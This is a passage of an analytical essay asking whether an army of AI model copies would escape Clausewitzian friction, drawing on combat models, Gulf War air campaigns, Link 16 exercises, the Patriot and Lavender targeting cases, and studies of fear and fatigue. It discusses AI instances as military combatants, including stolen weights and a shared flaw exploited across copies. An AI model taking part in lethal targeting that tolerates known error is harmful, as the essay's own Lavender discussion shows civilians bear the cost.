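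An enemy can also change his plans after someone has read them correctly. According to Watts, historians now think that Egypt and Syria meant to attack Israel in May 1973 and called it off late. An analyst who correctly reported the plan for May would have looked like an alarmist by June. Egypt and Syria did attack on 6 October, and even the day before, no national leader in Israel believed that war was imminent. *'Shadows of Uncertainty'* (2010), an article on chance in Clausewitz's thought, cites a warning by Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War in 1941, about the difference between "reading a man's mail and reading his mind". The codebreakers of 1941 could read intercepted messages, but an enemy's intentions are harder to learn, and he may not have decided yet.

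Watts concludes from this history that nobody will ever eliminate surprise, and that friction must therefore persist as well. That seems right, but Wohlstetter thought that the uncertainties might still be reduced. An army of copies that pooled its signals and was unaffected by boredom might suffer fewer surprises than the Americans did in 1941, but it would still face ambiguous signals and an enemy who could change his mind.

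### A battle in two equations

A force that knew nearly everything about a battle might still be unable to predict the result, because in some processes a tiny error grows at every step. Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models*, illustrated this with the formula x(n+1) = 4x(n)(1 − x(n)), in which each value determines the next. He started two runs at about 0.7, differing in roughly the sixteenth decimal place, and they stopped resembling each other somewhere between the 40th and 50th steps. An error in this formula doubles at each step on average, so measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only about ten steps.

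Three researchers at the RAND Corporation looked for the same behaviour in a very simple model of a land battle. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, let two forces called Blue and Red wear each other down step by step. If B(n) and R(n) are the numbers of troops at step n, then

B(n+1) = B(n) − R(n)/2048

R(n+1) = R(n) − B(n)/512

One Blue soldier therefore removes opponents four times as fast as one Red soldier does. If the two sides simply fought to the finish, their fighting power would depend on the square of their numbers, and Red would need just over twice as many troops as Blue to win. The model adds rules for calling in reinforcements and for giving up:

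| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for 300 reinforcements when | Red outnumbers it by 4 to 1 or more, or it has less than 80% of its original strength | It outnumbers Blue by 2.5 to 1 or less, or it has less than 80% of its original strength |
| Withdraws and loses when | Red outnumbers it by 10 to 1 or more, or it has less than 70% of its original strength | It outnumbers Blue by 1.5 to 1 or less, or it has less than 70% of its original strength |

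Reinforcements take 70 steps to arrive, and each side can have up to five batches of them.

When Blue starts with 830 troops, the results look sensible. Blue wins if Red starts with fewer than about 2,700, and Red wins otherwise. When Blue starts with 500, Red can win with as few as 884 troops and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changes many times in between. If those 500 had fought to the finish without reinforcements, Red would have needed more than 1,000 troops to win.

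Under the rules, starting with extra troops can hurt a side. A Red force of 1,240 outnumbers Blue's 500 by slightly less than 2.5 to 1, so it calls for help at once and receives 300 more troops at step 70. A Red force of 1,260 starts slightly above that ratio and does not call for help, so by step 70 it has about 280 fewer troops than the force that started with 1,240.

Timing matters just as much for Blue. Blue calls for help when it falls below 400 troops and gives up when it falls below 350, so a strong Red force can win by inflicting those 50 losses before help arrives. If one works through the rules with a Red force of 1,623, Blue has almost exactly 350 troops left when its reinforcements arrive, so it stays in the fight and eventually wins. A slightly larger Red force would have made Blue give up before they arrived.

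Dewar and colleagues traced the reversals to reinforcement decisions that depend on the state of the battle. When a script fixed the reinforcements in advance, the reversals generally disappeared. Vinyard describes another remedy, published in 1994 by an analyst named Cooper, in which the reversals also disappear if a side counts its reserves as well as its engaged troops before deciding to withdraw. The example suggests why, since Blue would no longer withdraw while 300 fresh troops were on the road.

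Watts calls the reinforcement rules a mathematical surrogate for human decision-making, but they don't include fatigue or fear. A program commanding a brigade could follow the same rules exactly and get the same reversals. So this kind of unpredictability requires decisions made in response to events, but people don't have to make them.

It is much less clear whether real battles behave like this. Dewar and colleagues hoped that mathematical chaos and the chaos of war might turn out to be related, but warned that "it is too easy to presume that they are necessarily connected". Watts goes further and thinks combat is probably unpredictable in the same way, given the model and the many physical processes in which scientists have found chaos.

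The remedies count somewhat against him. If a better rule for withdrawal removes the reversals, some of the friction in the model is just bad command, which a good commander could avoid. Vinyard also found that the reversals shrank about ten-thousandfold on average when he let the rates at which the two sides inflict losses vary at random, as they surely do in real fighting. Careless use of randomness elsewhere in the model could make the reversals worse. With the loss rates varying, more troops improved a side's chances almost everywhere, but either side might still win across a broad zone. This is ordinary uncertainty about close battles, which is less surprising than a side losing because it has too many soldiers.

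In *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity, and the Unpredictability of War* (1992), the historian Alan Beyerchen made a broader case without a combat model, arguing that Clausewitz already understood war as a nonlinear process. Clausewitz compared a theory of war to an object suspended between three magnets, which stood for passion, chance and policy. A real pendulum released over three magnets follows a long, intricate path and will almost certainly never repeat it. Beyerchen claimed only that Clausewitz saw in war "a messy mix of order and unpredictability", not that he anticipated chaos theory. This is an interpretation of Clausewitz, not a measurement, and it helps little in separating human from structural friction because one of the three magnets is passion. A force of copies would be free of passion, but its government and its enemy might not be.

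### The friction of size

Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier and historian who spent years collecting data on battles, tried to estimate how friction grows with the size of a force. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare*, he started from the fact that small units suffer much higher casualty rates than large ones. In intensive combat, a company of 200 soldiers can lose people at up to 70 times the rate of an army group of 100,000, partly because the larger force keeps many of its people out of the enemy's reach. But the average soldier in the company is only about seven times as exposed as one in the army group, which leaves a factor of ten to explain (70 ÷ 7).

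Dupuy attributed that factor to friction. He thought friction accumulates as units combine into larger ones, and weapons fall further short of the damage they could do in theory. He estimated that friction affects a force of 100,000 ten times as much as a unit of 200. If it grows at a steady rate between those sizes, each tenfold increase in numbers multiplies friction by about 2.3.

Dupuy regarded friction as a human factor, although this result sounds structural because it depends on size. In a passage from *Understanding War* (1987), reprinted in The Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities*, he attributed friction largely to the effects of firepower on "an aggregation of people". He added that exercises always run faster than combat because nobody in them fears for his life, and he believed that better forces manage friction better. These are fair reasons to think that people make the friction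 of size worse, but they are separate from the calculation. A ratio of casualty rates looks the same whether units slow down because their members are frightened or because they are waiting for fuel and for their turn on the road.

A more basic weakness of the calculation is that Dupuy obtained the factor of ten by removing one known cause and calling the remainder friction, so the factor also includes any other cause he missed. An obvious candidate is the share of troops who are actually fighting. The company's casualty rate comes from intensive combat, while on a given day many of an army group's front-line companies may hardly fire a shot. If one front-line company in ten is in intensive combat, an invented but not absurd figure, the average rate at the front falls tenfold. Together with the sevenfold difference in exposure, that accounts for the whole gap of 70 without any friction.

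A force's own casualties are also an odd measure of its friction. The enemy's weapons cause those casualties, so a low rate means first of all that the enemy did less damage than he might have. The factor could reflect the attacker's difficulties as much as the defender's.

Dupuy found a similar pattern in earlier eras and took that as confirmation. But armies have always had companies that were not fighting, so the rival explanation also predicts this pattern. Dupuy regarded the work as a beginning, and in *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare*, Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues (1986) acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically studied losses in modern war and that their data came from a few studies, mostly of the US Army and often done for other purposes. Friction seems very likely to grow with size, but the tenfold figure is weak evidence of how fast it grows and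 no evidence of how much of that growth a force of copies would escape.

### Cloud over Baghdad

Weather is the clearest structural source of friction. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi radar could hardly detect the American F-117, but the aircraft's laser-guided bombs needed a clear view of the target. On the second and third nights of the war, low cloud over Baghdad caused more than half of the planned F-117 strikes to fail or turn back. On 25 February, the second day of the ground offensive, commanders cancelled every F-117 sortie because of the weather. An F-117 without a pilot would have faced the same conditions. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, the coalition's chief air planner, came to see weather as his "number-one problem". Watts found the same complaint from the Second World War, when one planner of the bombing of Germany considered weather a greater obstacle than the German air force.

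Another problem in the same campaign was partly human. After the first three days, commanders moved most of the bombing up to medium altitude, out of reach of Iraqi guns and small missiles. Aircraft that dropped unguided bombs from well above 10,000 feet then had trouble hitting small targets such as bridges and dug-in tanks. Any attacker would have faced the guns, but the coalition flew higher because it was very reluctant to lose aircraft and crews. A force that did not mind its own losses could have stayed low, at least while it had aircraft to spare.

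A structural source of friction isn't necessarily permanent, either. By the Kosovo war of 1999, American bombers were using satellite-guided bombs that could hit a known position through cloud. Engineers had removed much of the friction of 1991 without changing anything about the pilots.

### Limits on prediction and the power of superintelligence

Some writers have used such limits to question how much a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could achieve. If part of the world is unpredictable for everyone, greater intelligence gives no advantage there.

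Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, quantified the argument in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). In his example, a ball bounces between round obstacles, and each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about its position by about five. If the initial uncertainty were the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, it would grow to about 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, which is as wide as the obstacles. Nobody can usefully measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so no intelligence could predict the thirteenth bounce.

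The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor relied on a similar idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that some tasks, such as forecasting elections and other political events, have a high level of irreducible error because the outcomes are partly random, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not forecast political events meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams. If they are right, and if war is like politics in this respect, an army of very intelligent copies would have little advantage in foreseeing what its enemy will do.

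Heninger's limit follows from physics and is hard to dispute. The claim that people are already near it is empirical, and it could be true for elections but false for battles. The American commanders of 1941 could presumably have made better use of their signals. A better forecast for the next night would have saved the planners of the F-117 strikes many wasted sorties, and they did not need a forecast a month ahead, which may be impossible.

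The best reply is that one can often win without predicting very far. Heninger himself noticed that good pinball players try to keep the ball out of the part of the table where its motion is chaotic. They catch it on a flipper, wait until it is still and shoot again. A commander can do something similar by keeping a reserve, or by choosing a plan that works in most kinds of weather. A force that can observe and react every minute also has less need to know what will happen in an hour. Copies that do not tire might be very good at all of this.

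Small advantages also add up. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 101 separate skirmishes has about an 84% chance of winning most of them, and with 1,001 skirmishes the chance is above 99.9%. The side can be nearly certain of winning overall without being able to predict who will win the next skirmish. But the calculation assumes that the skirmishes are independent, and shared error would make them less so. If the enemy finds a trick that fools one copy, it may fool the others too, and then the side's chance of winning most of a thousand skirmishes would be little better than its chance of winning one.

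## The case that technology changes the form of friction and who bears it

If one trick can fool every copy in a force, then removing human weaknesses has added a new weakness. On a third view, technology usually works this way, removing one source of friction, adding others, and changing who bears it. Watts holds this view alongside the structural one. He writes that however much technology limits friction in some areas, friction will "simply balloon in others", often where nobody expected it.

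His main reason is that new equipment has effects that nobody can foresee. Israel's early pilotless aircraft were supposed to find enemy targets, but on the way to the front they flew over Israeli units and showed that many were not where they claimed to be. Correcting those reports became more useful than finding targets. The example supports Watts on unpredictability, but in this case the unforeseen effect reduced friction.

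Watts also argues that what matters in combat is the balance of friction, meaning the difference between what the two sides suffer. In the earlier example, friction stretches a one-hour task to six, so two human armies each lose 5 hours and the balance is zero. If one army switches to tireless, loyal copies, it loses only 2 hours and gains a 3-hour advantage. Once the enemy switches too, both lose 2 hours and the advantage disappears, even though each side has cut its friction by 60%. Watts therefore calls the question of whether technology can bring one's own friction close to zero "a false issue".

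### Fighters that share a picture

Watts's main case is a series of American exercises in 1993 and 1994. Twenty F-15 fighters carried terminals of the Joint Tactical Information Distribution System (JTIDS), which connected them to a data network called Link 16. Their opponents were fighters that lacked the link but had support from AWACS, a large radar aircraft that directs fighters. A force much like these opponents had shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without loss in 1991. The linked F-15s won by four to one or better.

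RAND's *NCO Case Study* later examined how the link helped. Without it, pilots had to picture the fight from voice reports. Only one person can talk on a radio channel at a time, and an AWACS controller can describe about three aircraft in ten seconds. A fighter flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in that time, so RAND treated any report more than ten seconds old as useless. In a fight between four fighters and four opponents, with one AWACS, describing all nine aircraft takes 30 seconds, by which time six of the descriptions are out of date.

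Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each of which can carry a precise report on one aircraft, and a cockpit screen displays these reports. Pilots told RAND that this left them more time to think. Wingmen, who would otherwise spend most of their time keeping watch, could also attack. Fighters could approach from a good position before their own radars detected the enemy, or chase enemy aircraft towards other fighters that had switched off their radars.

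RAND's figures also suggest a more modest reading of the result. Over more than 12,000 sorties, F-15s with only voice radio destroyed 3.10 opponents per loss by day and 3.62 at night, while those with the link destroyed 8.11 by day and 9.40 at night. The link therefore multiplied the kill ratio by about 2.6. The F-15s without it were already winning by three to one, so they must have had some other advantage, and Watts's figure of four to one probably includes some of it.

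An account from AFCEA, an association for military communications, describes a larger change. The best British pilots had at best drawn against F-15s, but with Link 16 they beat F-15s that had only voice radio by about four to one. They had also adopted new tactics, so the improvement wasn't all due to the link.

The size of the gain is better established than the explanation for it. RAND had no measurements of what the pilots knew or how they made decisions during the fights, and relied on formal interviews with two pilots and conversations with four others. The explanation is still plausible, and it involves both structural and human friction. Each radar covers only part of the sky, whoever flies the aircraft, but the limit of three descriptions in ten seconds exists because people talk slowly. AI instances could send each other numbers over the same radio, so they would get some of the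 link's benefit without the link. The gain from the link therefore overlaps with the gain from replacing pilots with copies, and adding the two in full would count some of the benefit twice.

### Copies in both sides' cockpits

Watts expects the advantage to depend on the pilots again once both sides have a system like JTIDS. Each would then have a good picture of the fight, and the side whose pilots understood it and acted on it faster would win. The exercises did not test this, because the opposing fighters never had the link. His prediction seems right for human pilots, but it leaves open what would decide the contest if the pilots on both sides were copies of AI models.

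Suppose first that both sides fly the same aircraft with copies of the same model. Neither side has better pilots, so over many fights losses should be about equal. Most single fights would still have a winner, because one aircraft starts higher, has more fuel or happens to detect the other first. Each copy can predict an enemy copy as well as a friendly one, so a copy that always chose the manoeuvre it thought best would be easy to ambush. It would do better to choose at random among several good manoeuvres. Such predictions still depend on knowing what the opponent has seen, so hiding aircraft and planting false reports would become more valuable, and dispersed information would decide more fights.

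If the two sides' models differ in skill, the better one flies every aircraft on its side. Human air forces have a few aces and many average pilots, so the weaker force still wins some fights because of its aces. Copies of a model would all have the same skill, so even a small difference between the models would show up across the whole front. That difference might not last long, though. Training a better generation of pilots takes years, while a developer could load an improved model into every aircraft in days, if the tests went well. The enemy might also recover the model's weights from a wreck and practise against it until they found a mistake that all the copies make.

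With pilots this closely matched, the outcome would depend more on factors such as missile range, radar quality, and how many aircraft each side can build and keep fuelled.

### Where new friction comes from

Watts's argument from novelty explains why new friction might appear but not what produces it. One cause is that demand for information grows with the capacity to supply it. The military historian Martin van Creveld described this in *Command in War* (1985), writing of "information pathology" in the American army in Vietnam. Helicopters and radios let senior officers watch a company in a firefight and talk to its captain. The battalion commander might circle overhead, with the brigade commander above him and the division commander higher still, all wanting to know what was going on. The technology reduced the generals' uncertainty but gave the captain more work during the firefight.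 Van Creveld argued that an army short of information can either process more of it or organise itself so that each part needs less, and he preferred the latter.

Copies would avoid much of the captain's problem, because a superior could read an instance's working memory without interrupting it. But a superior can still read only so much, and a commander with access to everything may still try to make every decision.

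Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, found a similar pattern in the cockpit. As fighters became easier to fly, air forces also gave their pilots radars, guided weapons and electronic attack to manage. Bombers that used to need nearly a dozen crew now need two. Hughes, an American attack pilot, concluded that AI probably won't reduce the fog of war for the average combatant, because his superiors will ask more of him. That may well be true of individuals, but if two people can do the work of a dozen, the air force has gained a great deal, even if those two are as busy as ever. An army of copies might likewise load each instance to its limit and still be far better off than before.

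A poor fit between an information system and the problem it is supposed to solve can also create friction. Lindsay (2020), in *Information Technology and Military Power*, argued that the results of using networks and precision weapons depend heavily on "information practice", his term for how people actually use their systems in operations. The quality of that practice depends on whether the organisation's solutions suit the strategic problem. One of his successful cases is the British air defence system of 1940. German aircraft had to come over the sea, which suited a fixed routine for combining radar and observer reports. He was more critical of the special operations force with which he served in western Iraq in 2007 and 2008. It had become very good at finding and seizing individuals, and its systems kept it busy doing so when much of the problem was local politics.

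Loyal copies would be just as vulnerable to the Iraqi failure. They might make it worse, because a force that carries out a routine without tiring or complaining gives its commander fewer signs that the routine has stopped being useful.

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) applied economic reasoning to AI, treating it as a cheaper way to make statistical predictions. When the price of one input falls, the inputs used with it become more valuable, and for prediction these are good data and clear judgment. By judgment they mean, as Georgia Tech explains it, determining the best way to act in line with one's goals and values. An army that can make predictions at lower cost will make many more of them, and then needs more people to collect the data and decide how to act on the results. In their abstract, which Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) reprints, they expected military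 organisations to become more complex for this reason, and enemies to attack those organisations' data and judgment.

The argument assumes that machines predict while people judge. It predates general-purpose models that can plan and carry out long tasks. The imagined copies would do much of the judging themselves, which would remove some of the shortage of judgment. Data would still be a problem, because more intelligence would not supply missing photographs, and an enemy would have every reason to corrupt the existing ones.

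Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, reached a similar conclusion about sensors, networks, autonomy and computing taken together. They appear to reduce some aspects of friction but amplify others, and may introduce new ones. He called this the paradox of technology. The technology reduces friction where it makes up for human limits and uncertainty, but it also creates new kinds of unpredictability, which add friction. Gardner expects friction to last as long as humans are involved in war. Like Watts's condition, this leaves open what would happen without them.

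### Two cases of automated error

Hughes warned that shorter decision times would lead to mistaken attacks, and gave the American Patriot missile batteries of 2003 as an example. On 23 March that year, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, using criteria that were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace because their communications equipment had not yet arrived. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had not prepared them well for false alarms.

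Automation had dealt with one source of friction, since unaided gunners could hardly react to an incoming missile in time, but it exposed friendly aircrew to a danger from their own side. Better-trained gunners might have doubted the classification, and so might an AI copy in their place. But the copy would have lacked the same signal and radio equipment, and if the same model had made the classification, a copy would have been a poor check on it.

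In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described in *+972 Magazine* a case closer to present-day AI. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said a sample check had found it wrong in about 10% of cases, and that early in the war officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The military often bombed targets at home. Sometimes the strike came hours after the report that a man had come home, and killed his family after he had left. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

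If the officers' account is right, stale data caused the strikes on men who had left, and hasty review let wrong names through. Both also depended on a human decision about how much error to accept. The numbers fit Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument well. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each would take one officer about 18 working years. Prediction now took little labour but careful review still took a lot, so the army cut the review, and the people harmed were those it had wrongly marked and their families.

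A thousand AI instances could spend an hour on every name and finish in 37 hours. They would catch some errors, but only where the files contained the evidence. They could not detect that a man had left his house unless something was still watching it. Loyal instances would also follow a commander's order to accept one error in ten.

### New friction need not equal the old

These cases show that technology can add friction and move it onto others, but the new friction need not equal the old. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves called the overall effect of easier prediction on decisions "indeterminate", in a passage that OODA Loop reprinted. Manufacturers interpreted Link 16's message standard differently, and some aircraft had difficulty exchanging data in tests. A false report on a shared network can also mislead every pilot at once, whereas a misheard word on the radio might mislead only one.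 But these problems would have to be very large to cancel the gain from Link 16. At the daytime rates in the exercises, a force would lose about 32 fighters without the link, and 12 with it, while destroying 100 opponents.

Watts has several kinds of evidence that friction stays about the same over time. Besides the four-day limit, he points to air combat, where from the Second World War to Vietnam most pilots who were shot down did not notice their attacker in time. He also compared two whole campaigns and judged that friction was about as large in the Gulf War as in the German attack on France in 1940, despite the coalition's satellites and radar aircraft. He based this on how quickly each side could decide and act, and on how many good options it had left. Both are sensible criteria, but he acknowledges that no general measure of friction exists, and without one it is hard to know whether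 friction stayed the same or fell by half. The claim that friction will balloon in unpredictable places is also hard to test, because anyone who shows that friction has fallen can be told that the rest has not appeared yet.

His claim about the balance is stronger, but friction can still matter when the balance is zero. Suppose an attack works only if ten units arrive on time, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. All ten arrive on time in about 11% of attempts. If better technology raises each unit's chance to 95%, that figure rises to about 60%. A defender who only has to hold his trenches gains much less from the same improvement. Attacking could therefore become much easier for both armies even if their friction fell by the same amount.

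A temporary advantage can still decide a war. Germany had good radar in 1940 but no system comparable to Britain's for directing fighters with it. It built one later to defend against British bombers, but by then the chance to invade Britain had passed. The first force of AI copies might have a similar period in which its enemy still depended on tired and frightened people. How long that period lasted would depend partly on security, because an enemy that already had suitable aircraft and computers could steal a model's weights and run them much sooner than it could train an air force.

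## What fear, fatigue and low morale cost in measured performance

The size of that head start would depend on how much fear and fatigue reduce the human side's performance. Fatigue is easier to measure because researchers can keep volunteers awake. The evidence on fear comes from comparing real battles with trials in which nobody was in danger, since researchers can't expose volunteers to enemy fire.

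### Rifle fire in trials and in battle

David Rowland, an analyst at the British Defence Operational Analysis Establishment, made the best-known comparison of field trials with real combat. According to *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (Dupuy, 1990), it began when the British army was running trials with its own version of MILES, a training system in which rifles fire laser pulses at sensors on the soldiers. The defenders' rifle fire stopped nearly every attack in these trials, but in real wars attacks have usually succeeded.

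Rowland gathered data on more than 100 small-unit battles from the Boer War and the two World Wars and compared them with the trials. The trials were a much better baseline than a firing range because defenders had to spot moving men among trees and folds in the ground, which already made their shooting far less effective than it could be on a range. Soldiers under real fire were seven to ten times less effective than defenders in the trials.

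Rowland's later book, *The Stress of Battle* (2006), gives casualty figures for attacks without tanks, artillery or mortars. With one attacker per defender, each defender inflicts about 0.25 casualties on average, so the attackers lose a quarter of their men. With three attackers per defender, each defender inflicts about 0.5, so the attackers lose a sixth. If the defenders' fire were seven times as effective, these figures would rise to 1.75 and 3.5, more than the number of attackers per defender in each case. No attack would get through, which is roughly what happened in the trials.

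The baseline is somewhat uncertain because Dupuy described it in two ways. In another passage, which The Dupuy Institute reprints, he wrote that small arms in battle have had a seventh to a tenth of their *theoretical* effectiveness. He also said that moving from the proving ground to field conditions reduces effectiveness about as much as moving from field conditions to combat. If a factor of seven to ten covered both steps, field conditions could account for nearly all of it, leaving almost nothing to attribute to fear. The first description is more likely to be right, since Rowland set out to explain a gap between trials and battles.

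The comparison also doesn't show what caused the gap. Dupuy attributed it to fear, which he called the most pervasive feature of combat, but he acknowledged in the reprinted passage that Rowland had not tried to explain it. At least two other possible causes would also affect a machine.

Concealment is one possible cause of the fall in the defenders' effectiveness. Attackers in the trials could also use the ground for cover, so the baseline includes some of its effect. But attackers in combat have a stronger reason to stay hidden, because they risk death rather than the sound of a buzzer. Fearless defenders facing the same cautious attackers would not recover whatever part of the fall came from that caution.

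The other is return fire. A bullet that misses still cracks past and throws up dirt, unlike a laser pulse. In American experiments on suppression (making an enemy stop shooting and take cover), the effect grew as the rounds passed closer, became louder and arrived in greater numbers. Men duck partly out of fear, but also sensibly, because they are more likely to be hit if they keep their heads up. A force of AI instances would face the same choice with its machines. It could keep them exposed and get more shots from each, but the enemy would destroy them sooner, and they would then inflict no more casualties.

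### How far the shots went astray

Researchers can also look for the effect of fear in how far soldiers' shots land from the target. *Small Arms, Small Data* (Salt, 2016) collects 83 data points on this from 19 sources. Only 22 came from combat, mostly from Australian troops in Vietnam and British troops in Malaya. Another 35 came from range trials, and the rest from police shootings, qualification tests and the figures analysts use in computer models. Salt converted them all to one measure, the angle by which shots spread around the target.

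In his fitted lines, this spread is about 12 times higher in combat than in range trials at 50 metres, and about 7 times higher at 100 metres. The effect on hits is larger, because a shot can miss both sideways and up or down. For a target half a metre square, Salt's usual assumption, the lines imply that a soldier on a range hits with about half his shots at 50 metres and a fifth at 100. In combat he hits with about one shot in 200 at either distance, so his hit rate is roughly 100 times lower at 50 metres and 40 times lower at 100.

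That is much more than Rowland's seven to ten, but Rowland started from field trials, while Salt's baseline comes mostly from the firing range. If Dupuy was right that each of the two steps reduces performance by a factor of about seven to ten, together they should reduce it by a factor of 49 to 100. The agreement gives some support to the first reading of Rowland's result, though with only 22 combat data points it could also be chance.

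Salt tentatively concluded that stress explains most of the extra inaccuracy at short range, because soldiers shoot more hastily when the enemy is close. His data also fit another explanation. In combat, shots spread over about three metres at ranges of both 50 and 100 metres. Unsteady aim is an error of angle, so on its own it should double the spread when the range doubles. If soldiers were firing into a bush where they last saw somebody, the spread should stay about the same. Most of the combat data came from close country, and 42% of the Australian ambushes took place in the dark. Trained American snipers with night sights, by contrast, hit with one shot in six at an average range of 148 metres. They were better shots and probably in less danger, but they could also see their targets.

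Police shootings show a similar pattern even though they don't take place in jungle, which favours Salt's explanation. However, the pattern also appears in qualification tests, where visibility is good and stress is low, though there are only five of these tests, so they are weak evidence. Both explanations are probably partly right. AI instances would not shoot hastily out of fear, but they would still have to guess where in the bush the enemy was.

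### Marshall's claim about the men who did not fire

S.L.A. Marshall, an American journalist who served as an army historian in the Second World War, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that only about 15% of American infantrymen fired their weapons in combat. He said he had learned this by interviewing units soon after they had fought. If he was right, this would explain Rowland's result.

The evidence for this famous claim is poor. A New Zealand study based on painstaking interviews found that most of the country's soldiers had fired. American historians later showed that Marshall didn't have the time or opportunity to conduct the interviews he described. Dupuy, who knew Marshall, deplored his lack of documentation but still thought he was generally right. He considered Marshall a shrewd reporter whose impression many infantry officers shared. He also wondered how many New Zealanders would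 have admitted after the war that they had not fired.

Rowland's result does not confirm Marshall's figure of 15%, although Dupuy saw support in how close that figure is to one seventh, the upper end of Rowland's result. Rowland's result concerns the effect of fire, which depends on both how many soldiers shoot and how well they shoot. One soldier in seven might shoot as well as in a trial while the other six do nothing, or all seven might shoot badly. An army could try to persuade the six to fire, but persuasion would not help seven men who cannot see the enemy. Marshall's figure is of historical interest and is best left out of any calculation.

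### Soldiers without sleep

The effects of fatigue are much smaller in most controlled studies, at least for the first day or two. *Effect of various environmental stressors on target detection, identification, and marksmanship* (Tikuisis and Keefe, 2007) reports a series of Canadian experiments in which volunteers used a small-arms simulator to fire at targets projected on a screen. In the sleep experiment, 20 men stayed awake and active for 22 hours, then spent an hour watching for figures that appeared at random at a simulated distance of 200 metres and vanished after four seconds. Fifteen of every twenty figures were hostile.

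The sleep-deprived men took 3.29 seconds to engage a target, about 9% longer than the 3.03 seconds they took when they had been awake for only four hours. They fired fewer shots and grouped them less tightly, but about 55% of their shots hit, compared with 57% when rested. They confused friend and foe in fewer than 1% of cases, whether tired or rested. Caffeine gum fully restored their speed but not the tightness of their shooting.

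Other strains had surprisingly little effect. One group walked on a treadmill in the heat for up to four hours, until their average body temperature approached 39°C. Only 7 of the 11 subjects lasted that long, but they still shot normally. Neither battlefield noise nor cold that brought people close to uncontrollable shivering had a serious effect. After marching for two and a half hours with a 25-kilogram pack and moving sandbags for an hour, 12 volunteers were slower to detect targets during a long watch but did as well as usual in short, busy street scenes. Tikuisis and Keefe suggest that spotting a target rouses people enough to overcome the strain for the few seconds they need.

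The largest failure of attention in the series had little to do with any of these strains. In an hour of simulated sentry duty, people found nearly 80% of the stationary targets but only 12% of the moving ones, whether or not the sentries were cold. This may partly be because the moving targets were harder to see than the experimenters had intended. The subjects may also have lost interest, since they found the stationary targets in about eight minutes on average but had to watch for the moving ones for the whole hour. If so, boredom impairs a sentry far more than a sleepless night does, and an AI instance that watched the last minute as carefully as the first would have a large advantage in this one job.

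Tikuisis and Keefe stress that the subjects were safe, which limits the findings. Promising money for better shooting did not improve the results, which suggests that people were already trying hard, but nobody knows whether a tired man who is also frightened can still focus for six seconds.

Studies of longer periods suggest that mental work suffers before shooting or lifting does. Buckalew (1990) reviewed several for the US Army in *Soldier Performance as a Function of Stress and Load*. In one eight-day exercise, three artillery batteries each had four to six fire missions an hour, day and night. The crews became faster at aiming the guns, completing fire missions and bringing up ammunition. Practice evidently helped more than fatigue hurt, so we can't tell from the exercise how much harm fatigue did. But processing the fire missions, which is mental work, became significantly worse. In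 a 24-hour trial, even howitzer crews in ordinary clothing took somewhat longer to fire as time went on, and crews in full chemical protection slowed down rapidly and suffered more medical casualties.

American tank crews who worked for 48 hours without sleep got worse at some driving tasks and at keeping watch from a moving tank, but the researchers judged the decline too small to matter in practice. Longer sleep loss had a larger effect in a British field trial of the 1970s, which the psychologist Diana Haslam reported. One infantry platoon had no scheduled sleep, and all of its men had withdrawn after four nights. In another platoon, allowed three hours of sleep a night, about nine in ten men completed the full nine days. This fits Freeman's four-day limit rather well, and it also shows that three hours of sleep a night was enough to get most of the men past it.

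Averages like these also hide large differences between people. The Military Operations Research Society's *Human Behavior and Performance as Essential Ingredients in Realistic Modeling of Combat* (1989), the proceedings of a symposium where Rowland presented his work, describes an experiment with medical corpsmen who had volunteered to catch an infectious disease. Blood chemistry showed that they were equally ill, yet typically one in eight performed almost as well as before, while another stopped responding to his surroundings for hours at the worst of the illness. A commander can't easily tell in advance how a given man will hold up, but he would at least know that no AI instance would collapse from exhaustion.

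Reviews agree on which abilities sleep loss damages first, and Buckalew lists them as initiative, planning and the ability to combine information. This makes fatigue more harmful in a headquarters than in a trench. The sight of a target can rouse a rifleman who is 9% slower, but a staff officer who has stopped updating his map may not notice that anything is wrong.

### A planning rule for exhaustion

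In 1979, Dupuy gave planners a way to quantify exhaustion in whole units. As The Dupuy Institute describes his method, a fresh division has an exhaustion factor of 1.0, which multiplies its fighting power. Each day of normal combat subtracts 0.05, down to a minimum of 0.5 after ten days, and each day in reserve adds 0.1. A division that attacks for five days therefore falls to 0.75, then recovers to 0.95 after two inactive days.

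These factors are closer to a rule of thumb than to measurements. Dupuy based them on a preliminary assessment of the Second World War that combined casualties with fatigue, so they include the absence of dead and wounded men as well as the tiredness of those who remained. A force of machines would suffer losses too. Dupuy also said he knew of no research on how fatigue affects the speed of an advance, and had "arbitrarily assumed" that the effect is as large as it is on the use of weapons. One of his rules gives a tired division the factor of a fresh unit that joins it, provided the fresh unit has at least half as many men. That may be a reasonable guide to what the combined force can do, but it does not measure how tired the original soldiers are.

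The floor of 0.5 still gives an upper estimate of the advantage of not tiring. If fatigue never reduces a division's fighting power by more than half, even when casualties are included, a tireless division would be at most about twice as effective as a tired one.

### Soldiers who leave

Fear and fatigue make a soldier do less, and low morale can make him stop serving altogether. Recent figures are available from the war in Ukraine, but they use different definitions.

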